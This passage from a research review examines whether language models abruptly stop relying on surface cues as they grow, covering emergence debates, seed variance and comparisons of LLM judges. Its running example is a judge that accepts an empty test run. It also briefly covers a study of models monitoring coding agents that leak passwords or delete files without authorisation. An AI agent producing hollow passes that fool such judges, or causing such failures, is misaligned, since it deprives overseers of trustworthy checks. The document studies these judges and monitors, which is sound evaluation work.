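To settle how much rarity matters, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on text that varies in how often a phrase appears. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, notes that such experiments are uncommon at realistic scale because they are expensive. In one exception, researchers trained three 6.9-billion-parameter models on differently filtered text and showed that filtering could remove specific dangerous knowledge. The same method would work for the phrase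 "no tests collected", and developers could start with much smaller models.

### Who did what to whom

To interpret "The doctor was paid by the actor" without relying on word overlap, a model has to work out who paid whom. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) looked for this information inside models. They trained four models with 0.4 million to 57 million parameters (not counting those that represent individual tokens) on about 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. The models then had to answer questions such as "Who took a walk?" by finding the right words in a sentence.

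They compared three versions of each model. In the first, most of the parameters were random. In the second, the parameters came from training on Wikipedia and stayed fixed. In both of these versions, only the representations of individual tokens and a simple answering layer could adapt to the questions. In the third, the whole model could adapt. The scores measure how well the answers overlapped with the right ones:

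| Parameters | Random | Trained on Wikipedia, then fixed | Whole model adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24% | 36% | 45% |
| 3.2 million | 25% | 40% | 53% |
| 18.9 million | 26% | 44% | 64% |
| 56.7 million | 26% | 45% | 66% |

Predicting the next word therefore taught even the smallest model something useful for finding these roles. But part of the gain may come from adapting individual tokens. When Griffiths and Musolesi prevented nearly all of that adaptation, only the two largest models had a statistically significant advantage over random parameters, of about 3 and 4 points.

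The test also didn't include sentences where a surface cue conflicts with the meaning. In most English sentences, the person who acts comes before the verb, so a model can often identify that person from word order. A model that relies on word order will fail on the passive sentence about the doctor. The experiment shows that models hold information about roles, but not that they use it when a surface cue conflicts with it.

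### Larger models may organise the same skill differently

Griffiths and Musolesi then looked for neurons, small units inside the network, that were especially active for the person or thing performing an action, which linguists call the agent. They switched these neurons off and measured the change in score on questions about agents. They repeated this with GPT-2 and Pythia:

| Model | Parameters | Change in score after switching off agent neurons |
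|---|---|---|
| Own, tiny | 0.4 million | −2.9 points |
| Own, small | 3.2 million | −1.9 |
| Own, base | 18.9 million | +1.9 |
| Own, medium | 56.7 million | +14.4 |
| Pythia | 70 million | −8.3 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | −9.4 |
| Pythia | 160 million | −1.5 |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | −0.8 |
| Pythia | 410 million | +0.5 |

In each family, the smaller models depended more on these neurons than the larger ones did. Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that large models spread information about agents across more of the network, and that the original neurons can interfere.

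The first conclusion has better support than the second. The large gain for their own medium model comes from a single run in which its score on agent questions started at only about 10%. For the largest Pythia model, the gain is well within the margin of error. The experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia used five runs each, and switching off random neurons had almost no effect, so the weakening looks real. But the size at which it happens varies between families, since their own model with 57 million parameters no longer needed the neurons, while GPT-2 with 124 million did. They retrained only their own models after switching off neurons, so effect sizes aren't comparable between families.

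Information about agents is spread over more layers in the larger GPT-2 than in the smallest model tested, but over a smaller share of the total. Griffiths and Musolesi counted how many of a model's attention and feed-forward layers it took to account for 80% of the total effect on agent questions. The number rose from about 2 of 4 layers in the smallest model to about 21 of 48 in the larger GPT-2, while the share fell from 58% to 44%.

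If the pattern also holds for negation, an explanation of how a small judge processes "no tests collected" may not apply to a larger one. A developer who found the neurons that matter in the small model couldn't assume that they have the same role in the larger one. The experiment didn't test negation, however, and the pattern may depend on the kind of information, since the neurons for expressions of time still mattered in the largest models tested.

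### Does the association with the cue disappear?

When a larger judge rejects a log that contains "no tests collected" but ends in "exit 0", it might have lost the association between "exit 0" and success, or it might have kept that association but given more weight to "no tests collected". Some evidence from inside models suggests that old associations remain. Michaelov and colleagues describe work by Chang and Bergen, who found parts of Pythia models that predict the next token from the current one alone. These parts form early and remain throughout training, though they become less effective and less distinct. Michaelov and colleagues also cite a study of the OPT models by Voita and others, which found neurons that respond only to particular n-grams, with more of these neurons in larger models.

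These findings concern ordinary text, so they don't show what happens when a cue and a deciding phrase conflict. But together with Belrose and colleagues' results, they make it more plausible that larger models keep an association and outweigh it with other evidence than that they lose it. This would also help explain why RoBERTa-base answered "entails" more often when random characters made the text harder to read. The characters may have weakened the evidence against the cue, so that the remaining association had more influence on the answer.

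Researchers could test this on the two payments logs. They would run a judge on the empty log and replace its internal values for "no tests collected" with those it computed for "42 tests collected, 42 passed" in the other log, leaving "exit 0" unchanged. If the answer changed from no to yes, the judge's rejection depended on the deciding phrase. They could then remove the phrase's influence without replacing it. If the judge now accepted the log, but stopped accepting it once they also removed the influence of "exit 0", its association of "exit 0" with success would still be active. Such a judge might well accept an empty run if the deciding phrase were far back in a long log or worded in an unfamiliar way.

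## Is the change sudden, or does the measurement make it look sudden?

A larger model may still respond to a surface cue but give more weight to the phrase that decides the answer. If so, that weight could grow gradually with model size while the model's verdict changes suddenly. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about how many of the sudden changes in language models arise in a similar way.

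*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores stay near chance up to some model size, then rise well above chance. GPT-3 models, for example, could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until they had 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, three model families did no better than chance at around 10 billion parameters, but much better at 70 to 280 billion.

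The example closest to reading for meaning is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that its design was the reason. PaLM, which has a broadly similar design, later beat guessing with 540 billion parameters. But the next smaller PaLM had 62 billion, about a ninth as many, so the improvement could have come suddenly somewhere between those sizes or gradually across the range.

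Wei and colleagues noted that better training data can make an ability appear in smaller models, and that a score that gives no credit for partly right answers can hide progress. On six tasks, the models' error in predicting the right answer fell as model size increased, even while their scores stayed near the level of guessing.

### How all-or-nothing scores produce a jump

Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get every step right. If it gets each step right with probability *q*, given that the earlier ones were right, it completes the task with probability *q*¹⁰:

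| Accuracy per step | Success on all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.98 | 0.82 |

When accuracy per step, *q*, rises 18 points from 0.80 to 0.98, success on a ten-step task rises 71 points. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the slope for *r* steps as *r*·*q*^(*r* − 1). With ten steps, each extra point of accuracy per step adds about 1.3 points of success when *q* is 0.80, but about 8 points when it is 0.98. If a judge has to read the test counts of ten groups in a Rust log, its success on the whole log could stay low until it reads each group almost perfectly.

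Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that all-or-nothing scoring explains most claims of emergence. They gave GPT-3 models arithmetic problems and scored the same answers in two ways. Performance jumped with model size when an answer counted only if every digit was right, but improved smoothly when they counted how many digits needed correcting.

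A small test set can make the jump look even sharper. A model that solves one problem in 200 will score zero on a 100-problem test about 61% of the time, and will seem to lack the ability. Schaeffer and colleagues generated more problems and found that even the smallest GPT-3 models did better than chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified there appeared under one of two scores. One checks whether the answer matches the right one exactly, and the other checks whether the model gives the right option the highest probability. Both scores are common, so the 92% is weaker evidence than it sounds. The results for LaMDA, a family of Google models, are stronger evidence, because its jumps disappeared when they kept the same tasks but switched to a score based on the probabilities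 the model gave each option.

The GPT-3 experiment covered only four model sizes, though, with a 26-fold gap between the two largest. That is enough to show that a jump depends on how answers are scored, but not that performance changes smoothly between those sizes.

### A judge's verdict has a threshold

A yes-or-no verdict is especially exposed to this effect, because it hides everything except which answer is more likely. Here is a made-up example with the empty payments log. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of "pass" divided by the probability of "fail", so they are zero when the two are equally likely. Suppose that "exit 0" alone would give a judge log-odds of 2, and that "no tests collected" lowers them by *m*, the weight that the judge gives to the deciding phrase:

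log-odds of "pass" = 2 − *m*

Four judges of increasing size might then behave like this:

| Weight *m* | Log-odds of "pass" | Probability of "pass" | Most likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | pass |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | pass |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.38 | fail |
| 3 | −1 | 0.27 | fail |

The most likely verdict changes from accept to reject at *m* = 2, although nothing inside the judges changes suddenly. Developers often set a judge to always give its most likely answer so that its verdicts are repeatable. With that setting, the second judge always accepts this log and the third never does. If the judges instead chose at random according to their probabilities, the rate of false accepts would fall gradually from 73% to 27% across the four sizes.

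The flip is this sharp because the example has only one log. Suppose the cues in a company's hollow passes have strengths spread evenly from 1 to 3 on the same scale. The judge with *m* = 1.5 would accept three quarters of these passes, and the judge with *m* = 2.5 would accept one quarter. With the same judges, the change will therefore look more sudden on a test set of near-identical logs than on a varied one.

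*Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) argues that the explanation by Schaeffer and colleagues, which relies on probabilities, doesn't apply to models that always choose the most likely token. But it reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that the right token's chance of being among a model's top choices improves smoothly with size, and deriving an S-shaped curve for tasks that need several right tokens in a row.

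### Thresholds that remain with a continuous score

Du, Zeng and colleagues replied that changing how tests are scored doesn't remove every threshold. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), they trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They gave the models twelve tests and compared them by pre-training loss, the average error in predicting the next token of that text. On eight tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam and two sets of school maths problems), scores were no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

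On the two exams, Du and colleagues found the same threshold in the probability of the right answer. They also tried the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had recommended. It adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. This score improved before the threshold, but no model below the threshold beat 0.75, the score a model gets by assigning 25% to each of four options. So a smooth curve can be misleading too, because a model can improve its Brier score just by becoming less confident in wrong answers.

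Performance starts to rise at the threshold, but it rises gradually rather than jumping. The threshold is in loss, which depends on training as well as size. Models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters all followed the same curve, so a small model can get past the threshold with enough training text. Loss also depends on the text and on how a model splits it into tokens, so 2.2 isn't a usable cutoff for picking a judge from another model family.

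An average score can also stay flat while performance improves on some questions and worsens on others. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted the questions by difficulty. As training compute grew, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell and rose again. The two trends roughly cancelled out at first, and the average began to climb steeply once both were rising, even with a continuous score.

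One of the hard questions asks where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Wu and Lo say that small models overlooked the negation. On average, these models gave a probability of 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the question didn't include "doesn't", and 0.18 to the correct answer. But they also gave 0.29 to "cold to hot ever", which doesn't fit that explanation.

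The sorting may also have produced some of the U shape. Wu and Lo called a question hard if models below the threshold did badly on it. If the smallest models spread their probabilities almost evenly, a question could be among the hardest only if somewhat larger models were confidently wrong. Selecting those questions would by itself create a dip.

### Training runs of the same size can differ

Most graphs of performance against size show one training run per size. A second run with a different random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training data, can turn out very differently. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, used 200 seeds at each size to train small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers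 and one that mostly couldn't. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average score and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

A made-up example shows how this can mislead someone who trains one model per size. Suppose the chance of a successful run at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. With one run at each size, there is a 57% chance that the smaller models all fail and the larger ones all succeed, with a clean break at some size. That would look like a threshold, even though the chance of success rose in equal steps. In most other cases, a larger model would fail where a smaller one had succeeded, which would look like inverse scaling.

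The two groups also appeared when Zhao and colleagues measured error continuously, so the scoring method doesn't explain the split. They did find one sudden change in the chance of success itself, at three layers. No model with fewer layers managed the longer numbers, but some with three did. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so a graph of one run per size would probably have put the threshold in the wrong place.

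In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested whether models that learned to turn statements into questions followed a surface rule or the grammatical one. For "My unicorn who can swim will move", the correct question starts with "Will", but the surface rule, which always moves the first auxiliary verb, produces one that starts with "Can". The questions in training fitted both rules. In one comparison, 90% of the other training sentences had a structure that encouraged the grammatical rule, and they trained models with 80 seeds at each size. Most three-layer models got about 70% of the test sentences right. The six-layer models were more consistent. Most got 100%, but a few got 0% because they always followed the surface rule.

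They also reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models to random values, trained the models further, and tested them on MMLU, repeating this 80 times for each size. The models with 0.5 billion parameters split into a group near 0%, which hadn't learned to answer in the required format, and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The models with 1.5 billion parameters all scored around or above 25%. But the larger models went through the training data five times and the smaller ones only twice, so size may not be the only reason for the difference. The scores near 0% also suggest that a small judge's failures may come partly from trouble with the format of the verdict, not with the log.

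### Sudden learning within a single run

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found jumps during the training of Pythia models. It tested five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned one of the tasks, continuing a repeated series of numbers, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied widely between seeds.

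In the runs that Baherwani and colleagues plotted, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. They take this as evidence against the view that emergence is an effect of scoring. But a graph of probabilities can also exaggerate a jump. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 is barely visible on such a graph, though in log-odds it is as large as a rise from 0.09 to 0.91.

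Their better evidence comes from transplanting attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. They took these patterns from the copy that could do the task and put them into the copy saved just before it. This gave the earlier copy most of the later one's performance. So between the two saves, the model really had learned something new about which earlier tokens to draw on.

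In artificial puzzles that required a model to find a few relevant cells within a row, models went longer without progress when the rows were longer. With 512 cells, they made no progress in 10,000 training steps unless the researchers steered their attention to the right cells. If language works the same way, a judge might learn to take account of "no tests collected" in a short log before it can do so in a long one.

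Baherwani and colleagues found sudden jumps over the course of training. Across model sizes, the differences were in how often and how early the models learned a task. Their Pythia models were also all small, and the tasks were simple. *DreamingGoose* (2026), a study that converted transformers into a different kind of language model, offers a little evidence from larger models. Of its three runs with 8 billion parameters, two learned to retrieve information from earlier in the text, one after 6,500 training steps and the other after 11,000. In both, the error collapsed within about a thousand steps. The third hadn't learned it when training stopped at 16,000 steps. Someone who had trained only that one might have concluded that 8 billion parameters were too few.

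### What would show a real discontinuity?

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that the choice of score or a mixture of tasks partly explains many reported jumps, while some reflect real transitions. This seems right in general, but testing whether it applies to surface cues would take a demanding experiment.

The experiment would need models at many closely spaced sizes, all trained and evaluated the same way. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) reanalysed released models from three families and found that size, training method, checkpoints and evaluation all varied together, so it couldn't isolate a cause. The experiment would also need several seeds at each size, to tell a change in what models can learn from a change in how often they learn it.

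The score should be continuous, and for a judge a natural choice is the difference in the log-odds of "pass" between the two logs of a minimal pair. If the logs in the made-up example differ only in whether they include "no tests collected", that difference is *m*, which rises steadily while the verdict flips. Using the difference also cancels any general tendency of the judge to accept or reject. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* calls for controlling the prompts and the calibration, which is how well a model's probabilities match how often it is right.

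Finally, there must be enough pairs to measure low success rates and small differences. A discontinuity would then appear as a jump in the log-odds difference at the same place on the ladder in most runs.

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. A model can answer by comparing the countries' areas, by picking the country it has seen more often in training, or by always picking the country in a certain position in the question. During training, four sizes of OLMo 2 all relied first on frequency and then on position. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters kept relying on position, while those with 13 and 32 billion went on to use the actual areas.

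Chan and colleagues describe this as a critical model size. But they had only one training run for each size, so the difference between 7 and 13 billion parameters could be due to chance. They varied the prompt, but that doesn't rule out chance differences between training runs. Their smaller experiments also show that small models can learn to use the areas if they train on enough examples of the task. Models with 163 million parameters learned to do so when these examples made up 0.1% of their training text, but not when they made up 0.01%.

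Here is how some of the main studies compare with the standard:

| Evidence | Sizes | Training runs per size | What it shows about suddenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhargava and colleagues: word overlap, BERT | 6 | One released model, fine-tuned with two programs | The largest step moves when the program changes |
| Flipped labels, PaLM | 3 | 1 | Too few sizes |
| Yuan and colleagues: word overlap, Llama 2-Chat | 3 | 1 | Too few sizes, and the trend depends on the prompt |
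| Chan and colleagues: position and frequency, OLMo 2 | 4 | 1 | A possible threshold between 7 and 13 billion |
| Zhao and colleagues: grammar, small models | 2 | 80 | Runs split into groups, but two sizes can't locate a jump |

In the BERT results, the location of the jump depends on the fine-tuning program. With the common program, the largest gain on HANS came between BERT-base and BERT-large, but with the other program it came one size earlier. Someone who saw only one set of results could have inferred a critical size that the other set contradicted.

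The same caution applies to results that look gradual. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) measured how often models that take pictures as input answered a question when the picture was blank or the wrong one. The rate was 45% at 7 billion parameters, 39% at 32 billion and 28% at 72 billion. Per doubling in size, it fell about three times as much from 32 to 72 billion as from 7 to 32 billion, so the decline was not steady.

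There is no good evidence yet that models abruptly stop following a surface cue at a particular size. There is also little evidence against it, because few experiments could have detected such a change.

### Why a user may still see a jump

A developer who uses a judge acts on its verdict, not its log-odds. The payments code goes live only if the verdict is "pass". *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute also depends on what a score means for mastery of the actual task. For this developer, the all-or-nothing verdict is the score that matters, and switching from the judge with *m* = 1.5 to the one with *m* = 2.5 changes the verdict on every log like the payments one.

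The size at which this happens would differ between logs. If a log also ended with "all checks green" and its cues added up to 3 instead of 2, the judge with *m* = 2.5 would accept it. A developer who saw the first log rejected might think the new judge had learned to recognize empty runs, when its *m* was only high enough to outweigh the cues in that log.

A judge just past the threshold is also fragile. With *m* = 2.1, it rejects the payments log, but its probability of "pass" is still 0.48, and a small change to the prompt could make it wrongly accept the log again. The verdict alone doesn't show how close the judge was to accepting, so a developer who can see its probabilities should check them.

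Past tests may not help much when a supplier updates the judge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that if a small increase in size or training can bring out a new ability, tests of a model partway through training give limited assurance about the final one. A developer also gets one trained model rather than the average of 80, so if training runs split into two groups, as they did in the grammar experiment, a smooth rise in the share of good runs doesn't show which group this judge belongs to.

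## How much does size matter in a judge, and what can replace it?

A developer who can't predict the size at which a judge stops following a cue can still ask how much a larger judge improves accuracy, and whether something cheaper improves it as much. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare judges on thousands of items. Few of those items contain a surface cue that conflicts with the meaning, so the results mostly describe judging in general.

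### Small judges that can see the right answer

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, tested 16 judges with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. Two other models had answered questions from eight benchmarks in maths, science and general reasoning. Each judge saw the question, the correct answer and a model's solution, and had to decide whether the solution was correct. It did this 64,824 times with a one-word verdict, and again with up to 8,192 tokens for reasoning first. These are the accuracies of the 13 judges that could work both ways:

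| Judge | Parameters | One-word verdict | Verdict after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 84% | 86% |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 88% | 88% |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 89% | 87% |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 90% | 88% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 43% | 66% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 80% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 87% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 74% | 80% |
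| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 78% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 77% | 87% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 88% | 88% |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 90% | 87% |

Size matters a lot among the smallest Qwen3 models and very little among the largest. With one-word verdicts, going from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters adds 16 points, while going from 4 to 14 billion adds 2. Formatting failures explain little of the 16-point gain, because the smallest model failed to give a usable verdict in only 2% of cases. Size is a poor guide when comparing models from different families. Phi-4-mini beats a Llama model with twice as many parameters, and it beats the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 by 11 points on one-word verdicts.

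Laddha and colleagues tested no judge above 14 billion parameters, so their results can't establish their conclusion that reliable automated evaluation doesn't require large proprietary models. The levelling off may also come from the task, because a judge given the correct answer often only has to compare two numbers or two letters. A developer who wants a verdict on a test log has no correct answer to supply.

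The accuracies also make the judges look better than they are. On GSM8K, the two models whose work the judges checked solved 95% and 82% of the problems, so a judge that accepted every solution would score about 89%.

Among the better judges, the kind of question made more difference than size did. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters got 96% right on maths and 59% on general reasoning when it answered in one word. The ranking of judges also changed with the kind of verdict. Phi-4 gave the most accurate one-word verdicts but came ninth when the judges scored conversations from 1 to 5. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version of the same size with extra training in reasoning, came first. The conversation scores were compared with those of two much larger models. When the standard was people's ratings of summaries, Phi-4 was ahead again.

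### Three versions of GPT-5.4

*An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2* (Lail, 2026) compared the nano, mini and full versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. OpenAI hasn't published their sizes, but nano costs less than a tenth as much per token as the full model. Each of the 1,753 items has a request and four responses, one of which is the right choice. The judge scores each response from 1 to 10 and gets the item right only if it scores the right response above all the others.

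With a single score per response, nano got 52% right, mini 65% and the full model 72%. Lail also averaged eight scores per response, which helped all three:

| What decides the item | Items | Nano | Mini | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 475 | 68% | 83% | 87% |
| Answering the actual question | 495 | 75% | 80% | 82% |
| Mathematics | 183 | 61% | 68% | 75% |
| Meeting exact instructions | 159 | 42% | 40% | 45% |
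| Refusing harmful requests | 441 | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| All items | 1,753 | 71% | 79% | 82% |

The gap between nano and the full model is widest for factual accuracy, at 19 points. A judge can't spot a false claim without recalling the relevant fact, so this gap fits the earlier finding that factual recall depends more on the number of parameters than on release date.

The gap is smallest on items where the right response is the one that meets every explicit formatting instruction. These items are probably the closest to reading test logs, because one detail decides the answer and the rest of the text may look fine. All three versions did badly, and with 159 items, the differences between them could be chance. All three might do better with their built-in reasoning on. Lail had switched it off, though the prompt still asked for a short explanation before each score.

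### Which errors change with size?

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results of the Singapore study. Most of the 14 judges accepted nearly all feedback on students' programs, whether it was right or wrong. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was wrong.

One judge stood out. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the wrong feedback, the most of any judge, but accepted only 83.8% of the correct feedback, the least of any. The next table applies these rates to 1,000 pieces of feedback, and compares Gemini with a judge at the edge of the range typical of the others, which accepts 96% of correct feedback and catches 25% of wrong feedback:

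| | Judge at 96% and 25% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| False accepts (of 75 wrong pieces) | 56 | 35 |
| False rejects (of 925 correct pieces) | 37 | 150 |
| Balanced accuracy | about 60% | 69% |

Gemini is better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, but it makes twice as many mistakes in total, and nearly four in five of its rejections are wrong.

It is hard to tell from this study whether size changes either error rate. The judges included larger and smaller versions from several families, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, but their makers don't publish the sizes. Jain and colleagues compared the judges' performance with their Elo ratings, which rank models by how often people prefer their answers, and found that highly rated models could still be poor at catching wrong feedback. Larger models returned their verdicts in the requested format more reliably, which matters because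 almost 10% of all verdicts were unusable at first. But more than a quarter of the wrong feedback got past all 14 judges, so switching judges would not have caught it.

The prompt may have contributed to the leniency. Its one worked example began with a piece of feedback labelled "valid", and models can pick up an accidental rule from examples like that.

Gemini's result resembles zxpmail's report that the strongest judge rejected the most good work, but other comparisons don't fit that pattern. In *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) had models decide whether Java functions were correct and checked their answers against test results. Without special training, the stronger judge, GPT-4.1-mini, made fewer mistakes of both kinds than Qwen2.5 Coder with 3 billion parameters. GPT-4.1-mini accepted 23% of the faulty functions and rejected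 16% of the correct ones, while Qwen2.5 Coder accepted 36% and rejected 22%.

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) also suggests that a judge's severity is separate from its ability. The AI safety organisation had 16 models rate how serious coding agents' failures were. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the weaker judges, tended to give high scores, and GPT-5.4 nano could mistake a routine action for a disaster. Anthropic's Claude models, which included the most accurate judge, tended to give lower scores.

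In the made-up payments example, severity lowers the log-odds of "pass" for every log, sound or hollow, while ability widens the difference in log-odds between sound and hollow logs. A developer can change a judge's severity with a different prompt or threshold, so a high rate of false rejects alone is not a reason to choose a smaller model. None of these studies varied only the judge's strength, and they don't support a general rule that stronger judges reject more good work.

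### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge that writes out its reasoning spends more computation on each item without having more parameters. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, measured the effect on three sizes of Qwen3. The judge had to choose the better of two responses, and it saw every pair in both orders, so guessing would score 50%. Each cell gives the accuracy without and then with reasoning:

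| Kind of item | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 64%, 83% | 86%, 93% | 95%, 96% |
| Hard chat | 45%, 47% | 47%, 60% | 60%, 79% |
| Safety | 48%, 48% | 72%, 72% | 84%, 88% |
| Reasoning | 52%, 70% | 66%, 87% | 77%, 96% |
| Mean of the four | 52%, 62% | 68%, 78% | 79%, 90% |

Reasoning adds about 10 points to the mean at every size, which brings the 1.7-billion-parameter judge almost level with the 4-billion-parameter judge that doesn't reason. Using the smaller judge with reasoning may not save much computation, because reasoning multiplied its computation by between 1.3 and 2.9, and the larger model needs a little over twice as much for each token. The smaller judge needs less memory, though.

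The hard chat items involve subtle differences, including cases where the better-written response is not the more correct one, so they come closest to separating surface cues from meaning. On these items, reasoning raised the two larger judges' scores by 14 and 19 points but barely helped the smallest, which stayed below 50%. A judge that always picked the first response would score exactly 50%, since each pair appears in both orders. The smallest judge must therefore have leaned towards the worse response or failed to give usable verdicts. Jayarao and colleagues infer that a judge needs a minimum capacity before it becomes reliable, but they tested only three sizes, which is too few to tell whether that minimum is a sharp threshold.

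Reasoning doesn't always help a judge. Laddha and colleagues tested 13 judges that could give a verdict with or without reasoning, and 8 did better on general questions when they reasoned first. Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters rose from 71% to 95% on questions about what a pronoun refers to. On maths, however, 8 of the 13 did better with a one-word verdict. The judge already had the correct answer and was told to look only at the final result, so longer reasoning added little and gave it more chances to make a mistake.

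Judging code seems to benefit more from reasoning. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs of answers to programming tasks, with one correct and one faulty answer in each pair. The tasks were to write a program, repair one, or give the expected result of a unit test. The judges couldn't run any code. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, which reasons before it answers, beat judges of up to 70 billion parameters trained specially for judging.

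That result is striking for anyone who chooses judges by size, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The two 70-billion-parameter judges were built on Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, while Qwen3 came out in 2025 and had different training data. Jiang and colleagues also found that reasoning models did better as a group, so reasoning is probably part of the explanation.

Apollo Research had its 16 judges rate the severity of failures in 2,904 records of coding sessions from 1 to 10, with reasoning on and off. A model had inserted a failure into each session, such as a leaked password or an unauthorised deletion. Apollo measured how well each judge's ranking matched a reference ranking, with 1 for a perfect match. Without reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 mini scored between 0.67 and 0.72, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.89. Reasoning added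 between 0.06 and 0.09 for the small judges that improved significantly, but only 0.012 for Opus 4.8.

Even after that gain, the small judges were well behind the large ones. Apollo suggests that the large judges gained so little because every judge already had to write a structured justification, which may have given the large ones most of the benefit. The reference ratings came from a group of models working in several stages. Apollo's staff agreed with the ratings in 99 of the 100 cases they checked, but a judge that shares those models' habits would still look better than it is.

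### Telling the judge what to look for

Lail added one sentence to the prompt for each kind of item, such as an instruction to focus on whether the mathematical reasoning was valid. Lail wrote these sentences before running any experiment, so the results couldn't influence the wording. The added sentence improved the full GPT-5.4 from 72% to 75% with one score per response, and from 82% to 84% with eight. With eight scores and the added sentence, the mini version reached 82%, the same as the full version with eight scores and no added sentence, at about a quarter of the cost.

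Written criteria can help a small judge, but only if it can apply them. Jayarao and colleagues tried longer lists of criteria. On safety items, where a good response has to follow a policy, the longer list raised the 4-billion-parameter judge from 84% to 95%, a bigger gain than it got from reasoning, and the 1.7-billion-parameter judge from 72% to 84%. The smallest judge fell from 48% to 44%.

Seven solved examples raised the mean accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter judge by 4.5 points and took about eight times the computation, whereas reasoning raised it by 10.5 points with less than twice the computation. Crupi and colleagues found that adding one correct and one faulty function to the prompt as examples made no clear difference.

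For the payments log, the extra sentence might be "Reject the run unless at least one relevant test was executed". A small judge given that instruction no longer has to infer that a run without relevant tests proves nothing, which may be the hardest part of the task. But the sentence helps only with a failure the developer has already thought of.

### Several votes

Asking the same judge several times looks like the most effective substitute for size in Lail's results:

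| Scores averaged | Nano | Mini | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 65% | 72% |
| 3 | 65% | 75% | 78% |
| 8 | 71% | 79% | 82% |

Nano with eight scores performs almost as well as the full model with one score, at 40% of the cost. Most of the gain comes from the first three scores.

Part of this improvement comes from the scoring rule. Lail counted a tie as a mistake, and whole-number scores from 1 to 10 often tie. The counts below for the full model combine Lail's number of ties with the reported accuracies, on the assumption that these are ties for first place:

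| Outcome | One score | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|
| The right response wins | 1,240 | 1,410 |
| Tie | 353 | 77 |
| A wrong response wins | 136 | 243 |

Averaging removed 276 ties. The judge chose the right response on about 170 more items and a wrong one on about 107 more, which nearly doubled the number of wrong choices.

A judge that answers only "pass" or "fail" has no ties of this kind to break, and voting helps it much less. When Jayarao and colleagues combined several answers from the same judge, at three times the computation, mean accuracy rose by between 0.5 and 1.8 points. Voting can also make a wrong verdict more likely. In the made-up payments example, one judge gives "pass" a probability of 0.62 for the empty run. Taking the majority of seven votes would raise the chance of accepting the run to about 0.75.

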